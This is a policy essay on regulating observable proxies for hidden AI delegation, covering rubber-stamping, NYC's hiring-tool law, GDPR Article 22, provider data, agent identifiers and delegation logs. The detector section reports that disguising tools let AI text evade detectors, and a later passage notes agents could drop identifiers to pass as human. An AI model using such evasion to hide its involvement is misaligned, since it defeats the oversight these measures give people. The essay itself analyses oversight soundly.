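# Regulating observable proxies when AI delegation cannot be seen

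## What AI delegation is and why outsiders cannot see it

AI delegation means letting an AI system settle a decision, whether or not a human formally issues it. In a hospital, a bank or a government office, software can draft a decision for an official to sign, and the letter that goes out looks the same as it would without AI. This makes delegation hard to limit or even measure. Rules usually apply to conduct that somebody can check, but part of this conduct takes place in the signer's head. One response is to regulate related things that an inspector can see: the harm that decisions cause, the signature of a licensed professional, the purchase of AI services, or the computing power that those services use.

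### Assistance and delegation

Two physicians review treatment requests for a health insurer, and each receives a request for back surgery. The first reads the scans and notes, leans towards refusal, asks an AI system for its view, learns of a guideline she had missed, and approves. The second opens an AI system's finished draft, which recommends approval and gives reasons, and signs it. Both files now contain a request, an AI output, an approval and a licensed physician's signature, although the first physician had assistance and the second delegated the decision. The delegated approval may well have been correct.

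The randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate* gave US-licensed physicians diagnostic cases and a customised version of OpenAI's GPT-4. One group saw the model's output before answering, and the other group had to answer first. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark study of AI second opinions, both ways of working improved diagnosis over conventional resources, but physicians who collaborated with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone. So on test cases of this kind, a physician who adopted the model's answer might lose little accuracy, which is one reason people delegate. The experimenters knew who had answered first because they controlled what appeared on the screen and when, but a regulator who opens the file a year later has no such control.

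Both physicians at the insurer had formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, but they differed in real authority, which is effective control over what the decision will be. Economists have a formal model of this distinction. Real authority requires information, time, competence and the power to refuse, and an employer can take away any of these without changing the formal right. A sign-off, meaning a required approval by a named human before a decision takes effect, secures only formal authority.

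An approver who forms no judgement of her own is rubber-stamping, even if she is neither lazy nor acting in bad faith. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, can lead a conscientious reviewer to do this. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes a slower process in which reviewers lose the skill to catch errors once software takes over the work that maintained it, so their oversight is no longer a safeguard.

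A law that requires the signature anyway uses it as a proxy, something observable that a rule targets because it tends to go with conduct the regulator cannot see. The regulator hopes that physicians who must sign will also read. Gaming means changing the proxy without changing the conduct. Here, the insurer would collect every signature while the physicians still did not read.

### Who can see what

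The signer knows the most about how much she delegated. She knows whether she opened the scans and whether she held a view before she saw the draft. But if the draft was persuasive, she may find it hard to say what she would have concluded without it.

Her employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its decisions. It can log how long each file stayed open and calculate the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that the human reviewer changes or rejects. These are useful clues, but the deployer holds them, and outsiders get them only if it volunteers them or a law compels it to. The deployer can't see all AI use either. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a global survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, found that 70% of responding employees said they used free public AI tools, while 42% said they used tools their employer provided. Only two in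 five knew of any policy or guidance at work on generative AI.

The AI provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it, can see which account sent a request and how much inference compute the account used. (Inference compute is the computation used each time a model runs; training compute is the computation used to build it.) The provider cannot see what happens to the output afterwards. For example, it cannot tell whether a physician threw away a draft refusal or signed it unread.

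A regulator sees whatever records the law requires the deployer to keep or file, typically decisions, names, dates and complaints, while the person affected sees a letter giving the decision. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, only half of employees in advanced economies whose organisations use AI said their organisation tells people when AI makes or informs decisions about them.

### Concealment and its motives

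This would matter less if people reported their AI use, but many do not. In the same survey, 57% of employees admitted to using AI in non-transparent ways, such as presenting AI-generated content as their own or avoiding revealing that they had used AI. Two thirds had relied on AI output without evaluating it, which is closer to delegation, although that figure includes 24% who said they rarely did so. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that the survey covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries. It ran from November 2024 to January 2025, so its numbers are old for this subject.

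Newer surveys point in different directions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit*, reported a poll of 2,037 working American adults for WalkMe, a business software company. The share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own had fallen from 48.7% to 32.5% within a year. Atlassian, another software company, surveyed 1,006 American knowledge workers in spring 2026, and nearly 80% described themselves as entirely open about AI with managers and peers. But in a July 2026 poll of 7,200 adults by the AI platform Use.AI, which The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* covers, 46% said they would not reveal AI's part in work under their own name. (54% thought that other people should.)

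All three surveys come from vendors, and they differ in whether they ask what people have done, usually do, or would do. They may also undercount hidden use, since people who hide their AI use from a boss may hide it from a pollster. Even so, open use seems to have become ordinary in American offices, though a sizeable minority of workers still hide their use.

People have a reason to hide their use of AI. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which people who disclosed relying on AI were trusted less. People whose AI use was revealed by somebody else were trusted even less, but this favours honesty only where exposure is likely, and in many settings it is not. Researchers who took part in the study for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) often saw disclosure in science as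 an "honour" system because nobody could verify it.

Clinicians rate a colleague's skill lower the more the colleague delegates to AI. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 276 clinicians one of three descriptions of a colleague treating a patient with diabetes. On a seven-point scale of clinical skill, the colleague scored 5.93 without AI, 4.99 when using AI to verify a decision, and 3.79 when using AI as the primary decision-making tool. The participants were a convenience sample from a single health system, but the differences are large. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, the kind of use made no significant difference to laypeople. The 1,276 adults in that study rated a physician as somewhat less competent and less trustworthy after any mention of AI, even for administrative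 work.

A physician who delegates therefore has good reason to describe the work as checking. Being vague may also help. In the news experiment *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), detailed disclosures lowered readers' trust, but a one-line notice did not.

The penalty varies, though. Atlassian also ran an experiment in which 961 workers judged the same email with or without a note that AI had helped. The note cut their willingness to recommend the email's writer for a prominent project by 24 percentage points, but the stigma of laziness nearly disappeared in workplaces that celebrate AI use. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) mentions an advertising study in which disclosure had both positive and negative effects, and notes that all the disclosure experiments it reviews used American, Dutch or British samples.

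### What a text detector can establish

AI-text detectors might reveal AI use that people do not disclose, and they have become good at the simple cases. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 passages that people wrote before 2022 and 297 passages that current AI models wrote from a short prompt. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. None of the three missed more than 1% of the AI passages. But when the models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed 10% to 18%, and about a quarter or more in scientific writing.

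Text with mixed authorship is common and harder to classify. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) cite usage data in which nearly two thirds of writing-related ChatGPT conversations involve changing text that the user supplied. They studied academic peer review, where several conferences let reviewers use AI to polish their prose but not to supply the content. These policies come about as close as any existing rules to permitting assistance while forbidding delegation. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero caught 98.3% and 95.8% of the reviews that a model had written outright, but they also labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the human-written, AI-polished reviews as AI rather than mixed. For a conference with 75,000 reviews, a 3% error rate could mean 2,250 false accusations.

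Detectors did worse in other tests. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a model lightly rewrite 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results, depending on the period the abstracts came from, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. After a commercial tool disguised the AI text, both detectors missed at least 96% of it. Saha and colleagues disguised their reviews by a different method, and the same two detectors still marked 92.8% and 86.7% of the fully generated ones as at least partly AI. Evasion therefore depends heavily on the tool and on how one counts a "mixed" verdict. However, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays from before ChatGPT and found that counting "mixed" verdicts as AI and lowering the confidence threshold raised GPTZero's false-positive rate by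 an order of magnitude.

Even a detector free of these errors would identify only which words came from a machine, not who made the decision. A physician can study a file for half an hour, decide to refuse, and have a model write the letter, which the detector will flag. Her colleague can ask the model for a verdict, accept it, and type two sentences of explanation himself, and his letter will pass. Saha and colleagues built something like the first case into their data by taking the main assessment points from human reviews, 163 words on average, and having a model expand them to 679, so that most of the wording came from the model. Karr and colleagues report that, in their results, detectors pick up model involvement "in the wording, not ownership of the ideas". Many decisions also contain no prose to test, only a tick beside "approve".

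### Why limits on delegation need something to hold on to

The larger worry behind these questions is what happens when delegation becomes widespread. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human labour and thought. If AI systems replace both, people could gradually lose their influence without any machine seizing power.

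The countermeasures they list include mandatory human oversight for critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in specific domains, taxes on AI-generated revenue, and cultural norms that support human agency. They expect these measures to serve "mostly as stopgaps". Each one gives up some of the value AI could produce, and the more it gives up, the stronger the incentive to evade it. Companies may hand authority to AI systems even when doing so violates the spirit or the letter of the law, and countries that restrict AI may fall behind those that do not.

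Hidden delegation strengthens that argument, because it makes an oversight mandate easier to evade. It also complicates one of the measurements that Kulveit and colleagues propose, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, because someone would have to know which decisions those are. Some lawmakers have still targeted AI use directly, as New York City did with its law on automated hiring tools. The alternative is to regulate an observable proxy for AI use.

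A hypothetical health insurer uses an AI system to draft one million claim decisions a year, and ten licensed physicians sign them. Each physician would sign 100,000 decisions a year, or 400 a day over 250 working days. In an eight-hour day without a break, that leaves 72 seconds per decision.

That is too little time to study 400 medical files, but the physicians may still be deciding some of the claims. They might pass 380 routine claims at ten seconds each, which takes about an hour, and spend about 20 minutes on each of the remaining 20. Or they might sign all 400 in a morning. In both cases the regulator would find a million valid signatures at the end of the year.

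Three questions apply to any proxy that a regulator might impose on this insurer. Does the proxy track delegation, giving a different result when physicians decide claims than when they only sign off on the AI's decisions? How much would it cost the insurer to game the proxy, compared with what it saves by delegating? Does the proxy leave a human with real authority over the claim?

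## Laws and logs that target delegation directly

A law can regulate delegation itself instead of a proxy for it. A law that reaches insurers through their signatures or software spending also burdens those whose physicians decide every claim, while a law about delegation places the duty on the insurers that delegate. It can also require an organisation to tell people when it used a machine in a decision about them. Lawmakers have written such rules, and engineers have proposed records that would show what an AI system did and on whose authority.

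### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores or sorts job applicants and candidates for promotion, but excludes everyday tools such as spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, lists employers' duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer may use a covered tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

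The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The city law, however, sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing that figure.

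These duties apply only when the employer uses the tool to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. Under the city's rules, as summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people or other factors had supported. The original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The final version comes closer to a legal definition of delegation, because it depends on how far the employer defers to the software.

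That is also the law's weakness. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) points out that two employers can use the same model and have different legal duties because they give its score different influence. Suppose an employer ranks applicants on a software score, a CV review and an interview. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but not if the score counts for 32% and the others for 34% each. Outsiders cannot see the weights, and a recruiter who looks at the score before the interview may give it far more influence than the written policy allows. The employer decides whether its tool is covered, and Wright and colleagues note that the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision.

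The hypothetical health insurer could escape a similar law on claims in the same way. It could adopt a policy that lists the AI draft as one factor, with no more weight than the medical file or the clinical guideline, while its ten physicians went on signing unread drafts. To prove a violation, the regulator would have to show what each physician had weighed.

### What an employer's silence means

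In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to check 391 employers for audits and notices as a job seeker would, with up to 30 minutes for each employer. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The students did not apply for anything, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants.

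The figures do not show that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. Some of the employers with nothing on their websites are violating it and others are not, but they look the same from outside. Such an employer may not use a covered tool. It may use one and have decided that the law does not apply, or it may never have heard of the law. It may be waiting for an auditor, or be withholding a finished audit to avoid legal risk. It may also have sent its notice by email, or have posted everything on a page that the students did not find.

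Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". A compliance rate is the number of employers that comply divided by the number that the law covers. The researchers could count the first number, but the second depends on facts and judgements that employers do not disclose. Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance with the audit duty if the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, but 6% if it covered 300.

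A follow-up survey of the employers did not settle the matter. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied an audit, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York City jobs, to comply with the law. That last answer is the study's best evidence that a law about delegation can reduce delegation, though it is one company's account of itself. Other employers seem to have misread the law. Several told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt them, and one posted a bias audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

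Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, while an industry report they cite found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Tracking software often includes AI without meeting the law's test, so the gap doesn't measure evasion. The city kept no public register of audits, and some employers and auditors posted the new year's audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier record.

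Employers have financial reasons to stay silent. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for a single continuing violation at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A published audit that shows bias could help the plaintiff in a discrimination case that costs far more. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but people in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it. These interviews can't establish how often this happens, but they suggest that published audits overrepresent employers with good results.

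### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The city had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, data and methods, and public posting. (Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that offers such audits, so stricter enforcement would bring it business.)

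The difference between one and 17 suggests that the city read the documents carelessly. The sample was also limited, because all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Even a perfect review of their documents would have revealed nothing about employers that had not published one.

The city relied on complaints to find the others. An applicant who does not know that software rejected her will not know to complain, and complaining was hard even for someone who did know. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the right agency. One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

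The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. The law gives outsiders so little information that such evidence would be missing whether or not employers complied. The agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

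There is some dispute about how much of this failure is due to the law and how much to the agency. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the agency no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, enforcement could improve under the existing law, and the agency has agreed to hold more interviews and ask for demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration can show that the software ranks applicants, but not how much a recruiter relied on the ranking six months earlier.

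New York City also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, and a separate state audit criticised it for this (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026).

Lawmakers could avoid the argument over weights by covering every use of AI in hiring. Notice duties are already spreading. Amendments to Illinois law, for example, have required notices about AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). But requiring a notice for every use would treat a recruiter who asked AI to tidy up an interview summary the same as one who let it choose the candidate. Applicants would learn that AI was used somewhere in the process, which they may already assume, but not who made the decision.

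### "Solely" automated decisions in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, uses a much higher threshold. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Decisions that use health data need explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest. If a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

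Read literally, "solely" means that Article 22 doesn't cover a decision if a human is involved anywhere in the process. Suppose the hypothetical insurer operated in Europe and let its AI send out a million decisions a year without signatures. It could escape the article by paying someone to click "approve" on each claim after five seconds, which would take about 1,390 hours a year, or roughly 70% of one full-time job. The AI would still decide as many claims as before. Claimants would be worse off, because they could no longer use Article 22 to demand human review of decisions that a human had officially made.

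European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they endorsed in 2018, which state that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The review must be meaningful, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. This comes close to requiring real authority, and it should catch the clerk with the approve button. The ten physicians are a harder case. They have the training to judge a claim and the formal power to reject any draft, so whether they meet the guidelines' test depends on whether they actually consider the claims. This test is better than the literal rule but harder to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a human was present but mostly cannot check whether the human exercised judgement.

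The EU Court of Justice closed part of the gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score, and SCHUFA declined to give details, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. On that view, the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the bank did not know how the score was produced.

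The Court rejected that view and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Having a loan officer sign off on whatever the score implies therefore no longer keeps the score outside Article 22.

Whether a bank "draws strongly" on a score is still a matter of degree, but records can help to answer the question. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. A regulator with access to the files can check for such a pattern without knowing what any loan officer was thinking. The pattern is not conclusive, because if the scores are accurate, a careful officer will also agree with them most of the time.

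How far the ruling reaches is also uncertain. In the SCHUFA case, one company produced the score and another used it, and the Court worried that this division would leave people unprotected. The insurer, by contrast, runs its own AI system and employs the physicians who sign, so a claimant can direct every question to the same company. A court might still treat the AI's draft as a decision in its own right, but the SCHUFA ruling does not settle the point. The argument for treating it that way would be stronger if the insurer bought finished recommendations from an outside vendor.

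### What an AI provider can see

Under all of these laws, regulators rely heavily on what organisations report about their own decisions. The requests an AI provider receives are an independent source of information, and they include AI use that people might hide from a pollster.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic studied how often humans were involved when its Claude models worked as agents. An agent is an AI system that can act through software tools, for example by running code or sending an email. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (individual uses of a tool) from its public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, and had Claude classify them. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement. The true share is probably lower, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes classified calls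 as having human involvement when they had none. Human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones.

Anthropic can see more of what happens in Claude Code, its programming product, because it can follow a session from start to finish. By default, users must approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary, and it advises policymakers against requiring human approval of every action.

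That conclusion is plausible for programming, where a user can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic acknowledges that checking an AI's output may take significant effort in law, medicine or finance. It also sells agents, so it would benefit from lighter approval rules. A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but these are also Claude Code sessions. Other companies' use of the API, which would include an insurer's, remains much harder to observe. Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into one session, so it classified each tool call in isolation.

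Such a classifier would probably misclassify the insurer's requests. A request might ask for a draft decision for a physician to review, and the classifier would reasonably count a human in the loop even if the physician signed without reading. The opposite error is also possible because, as Anthropic notes, a human may later review the work of an agent that appears to act alone.

Provider data also raises a privacy problem, since the insurer's requests would contain medical records. Anthropic used a tool that groups similar activity and reports only the groups, leaving out any with too few customers. Anthropic's researchers could not manually inspect the underlying data. These protections make sense for patients, but they hide the conduct of any single insurer. To get data on one company, a regulator would need the provider to remove some of this protection and report on its own customer.

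An insurer can also avoid the provider altogether by running an open-weight model itself. Developers of these models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with suitable hardware can do this. No provider then has usage data, and an outsider might at most see signs of the computing power involved. A law requiring providers to report delegation would give companies that wanted to hide it a reason to run their own models. Hospitals and insurers also have good reasons to do so, such as keeping medical records in-house, so a regulator could not treat the choice as suspicious.

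### Agent identifiers

Some researchers want agents to identify themselves. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, analyses AI agents as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for what can go wrong when one party entrusts work to another. He argues that monitoring, a conventional remedy, may not work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale, and that visibility into agents requires new technical and legal infrastructure. Chan and colleagues (2024), cited by both Kolt and Anthropic, examined agent identifiers as one way to provide this visibility. An identifier is a label that shows the other party to an interaction that it is dealing with an AI agent. It might also name the system and the person or company responsible for it.

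Identifiers suit agents that deal with outsiders. An airline could see that an agent had made a booking and know whom to contact if something went wrong. Identifiers work less well when an agent has no label. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that Kolt describes, types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser much as a person does. A website therefore cannot tell whether an unlabelled visit comes from a person or from an agent whose owner left the label off. New York's regulator faces the same uncertainty with an employer that has posted no audit.

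A website could turn away every visitor that had neither an agent's label nor proof of being human. People would then have to prove they are human to read a page, which is a real loss of privacy. Someone running a model on their own computer could still remove the label and try to pass the model off as a person.

Identifiers would not reveal the insurer's delegation, because its AI system does not need to contact the claimant, the hospital or the regulator. The human physician who signs handles all outside contact.

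### Logs that tie actions to an authorisation

The insurer could keep better records inside the company. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) explain why ordinary logs are not enough. They use "delegation" more narrowly than this subject usually needs, to mean a lasting authorisation that a user or service gives to an agent. Ordinary logs record who did what to which file, and traces record which step triggered another, but neither necessarily records which authorisation an action belonged to.

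For example, a physician asks an agent to check one patient's claim and, while it is working, asks it to compile statistics for her manager. The agent opens the patient's file, searches the claims database and emails a summary. The log shows three actions by the same agent on behalf of the same physician. An investigator may be unable to tell from the log whether the agent opened the file for the claim or for the statistics.

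Mishra and Sharad state this as a proposition. Let *E* be the set of recorded actions, *D* the set of delegations, and *R* ⊆ *D* × *E* the relation that pairs each action with the delegation that authorised it. If nothing in the log depends on *R*, the log would be the same under a different relation *R′*, so nobody can recover *R* from the log alone. The proof is almost immediate. Their example contains a slip, because its two supposedly different ways of sorting six actions give the same result. Moving any one action to the other delegation fixes this.

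Mishra and Sharad propose recording the link when the action happens. A gateway between the agent and its tools attaches a delegation identifier to each action and records when one agent passes work to another, so that an investigator can trace a sub-agent's actions back to the original authorisation. The design is meant to distinguish an action that nobody delegated from an action whose record is missing, which outsiders cannot do under Local Law 144. Mishra and Sharad work for Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log analysis software, so they have a commercial interest in the idea, though the logical point does not depend on it.

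The gateway protects privacy better than provider data does, because it doesn't need to inspect prompts or file contents. Its records still show which patients' files an agent opened, so they need protection too. It can also work with a locally run model, since it sits between the agent and the tools. But the deployer has to install it and send all of the agent's work through it. A physician who pastes a file into a public chatbot on her phone bypasses it. A regulator would also need a legal right to inspect the logs and a way to know whether they were complete.

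Even a complete log may not show whether a human made the decision. Mishra and Sharad state that their system attributes actions but does not verify intent. Suppose the insurer's log shows that the AI's draft refusal appeared on the physician's screen at 9:02:32 and that she approved it at 9:02:34. She cannot have studied the file in two seconds, so unless she had looked at it earlier, the log is good evidence of rubber-stamping. If she had approved it at 9:03:44, she could have spent the 72 seconds reading the draft or answering an email. An insurer that expected the regulator to check these times could make the approve button appear only after a minute.

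Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, found a similar imbalance in what people publish about agents. Of the 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources they reviewed, 37 clearly showed records of what an agent did. Only six clearly showed where someone could stop the agent, four showed an independent check of its work, and one showed how an affected person could challenge the result. They chose sources rich in technical detail, and they note that companies may have controls that they do not describe in public. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how often such controls exist, but they suggest that designers find it easier to explain how they record an action than how anyone can contest it.

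Shi and DiFranzo argue that a log is only evidence, and that accountability also requires someone who can question the decision and have it corrected. They add that a human checkpoint must come before the consequence, because one that comes after a payment has gone out "records consent too late". The insurer's physicians sign before the refusal goes out, so its checkpoint meets that requirement. But a claimant who obtained the log could learn which system drafted the refusal, who signed it and exactly when, but not whether the physician had considered her case.

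## When regulating a proxy works

A two-second approval is evidence, though not proof, that a physician skipped the file. A regulator who cannot watch her read has to decide how much weight to give it. Economists call it moral hazard when one party's hidden actions affect another party's results. Their work on it helps explain when a proxy is worth using, and why people often respond by changing the proxy instead of their conduct.

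### Signals that carry information

In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) analysed a principal who hires an agent and cannot see how hard the agent works, only an outcome *x* that depends on the agent's effort *a* and on luck. If pay depends on *x* alone, a hard-working agent can lose money through bad luck. Holmstrom asked when a second signal, *y*, would allow a contract that leaves both parties better off.

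In his model, it does so if and only if *y* is informative about effort. Let *f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) be the probability of a given outcome and signal when the agent's effort is *a*. The signal is uninformative if this probability splits into two factors:

*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*, *a*)

Effort then appears only in the factor without *y*, so someone who already knows the outcome learns nothing more about effort from the signal. If no such split exists, the signal has some value, however noisy it is. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's machine breaks down, and an inspection may show that the failed part was outside his control. The best contract then pays him more than if he had maintained that part, even if the machine ran for the same length of time.

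The hypothetical insurer's signatures fail this test because every file carries one, whether or not a physician read it. Approval times can pass it. Suppose physicians who rubber-stamp approve 60% of files within five seconds, and those who decide for themselves approve 10% that fast. A single fast approval proves little, but in a random sample of 20 files from one physician, the regulator would expect about 12 fast approvals if the physician rubber-stamps and about two if the physician doesn't.

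Holmstrom assumes that the signal costs nothing to collect, and he does not establish how much it is worth. He notes that a principal can save money by checking at random or only after a bad outcome. If a check reveals the agent's conduct precisely and the penalty can be very high, even rare checks are enough.

Penalties usually have a limit, however. *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) shows that an informative signal may be worthless if the contract cannot adjust the payment to reflect it. A regulator has the same problem if a wrongful refusal already brings the maximum fine, because evidence that nobody read the file cannot raise the penalty.

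### When effort follows the measure

In Holmstrom's model, the agent can influence the signal only through effort. Most jobs involve several tasks, though, and rewarding the one that is easy to measure can draw effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate this with proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

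Suppose the employer can measure one task perfectly and another not at all. Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the value of an extra unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and let *k* be the amount of unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best reward per unit of the measured task is *B*₁ − *kB*₂. For example, a regulator might reward physicians for writing longer justifications. If a unit of writing is worth 1 and displaces half a unit of reading, and a unit of reading is worth 3, the best reward is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the regulator should discourage the writing even though it has some value.

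They also give conditions under which the best contract has no performance pay. In their example, a builder renovates a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and the work is worthless without it. If the builder can freely shift effort between the two, any bonus for speed will lead him to neglect the details, so the owner should pay a flat fee. This works only if the builder will do some careful work without a bonus. Many physicians probably would, but an insurer that saves money on every minute of their time has a reason to push them to work faster.

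Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another, and offering strong incentives only to the first. The insurer could set speed targets for physicians who handle routine claims and none for those who handle difficult ones. A regulator could ask for this division without knowing what any physician was thinking, though it would depend on the insurer to sort the claims honestly.

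### Harm that nobody can trace

Sometimes a regulator can measure a harm but not find out who caused it. For example, chemicals from several farms may wash into the same stream, in amounts that depend on both the weather and farming methods. In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, Segerson (1985; journal article 1988) proposed charging each farm according to the total pollution in the water. If the pollution *x* exceeds a target *X*, each farm pays *t*(*x* − *X*), a fixed penalty *k*, or both. If the charge includes *t*(*x* − *X*), farms receive a subsidy when pollution is below the target.

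Segerson's scheme depends on each farm paying the full charge rather than a share of it. Suppose each extra tonne of pollution does $100 of damage and ten farms share the stream. If the farms split a $100 charge equally, a farm that cut its pollution by a tonne would save only $10, so it would not make a cut that cost $60. Under Segerson's scheme, the farm saves the full $100 and makes the cut. The ten farms together pay $1,000 for each extra tonne that does $100 of damage, but Segerson accepts this mismatch because charging each farm in full removes the incentive to leave the cuts to others.

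A careful farm can therefore owe money because of a rainstorm or a careless neighbour. The regulator also needs to estimate each farm's costs, the damage from pollution, and how each farm's methods affect the water.

Some harms from delegation may be just as hard to trace. If reviewers lose their skills once software takes over, a regulator could test how well a state's physicians judge claims without AI, and charge every insurer for a decline. The regulator could do this without knowing which insurers had delegated, but it would have to know how much one insurer's AI drafts affect the skill of physicians across the state, which is probably much harder to model than how a field drains into a stream. *Nonpoint Pollution Control* (2003) notes that economists have also proposed taxing or limiting inputs, which could mean fertiliser for farms and AI services or computing power for AI delegation.

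### Proxy crimes and the innocent

Criminal law also uses proxies, and a mistake there can send someone to prison. In *Proxy Crimes*, Bystranowski and Mungan (2022) use the title term for conduct that is at most marginally wrong but is punished because it tends to accompany wrongdoing that is hard to deter or prove. The classic example is possession of burglary tools. Carrying a crowbar harms nobody, but a ban makes it easier to convict burglars. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham called such crimes "presumed offences" and included the old English felony of concealing the birth of an illegitimate child, which lawmakers treated as a sign that the mother had killed the child or intended to. More recently, Britain, Australia and Denmark have made it possible to punish citizens for travelling without a legitimate purpose to areas that terrorist groups control.

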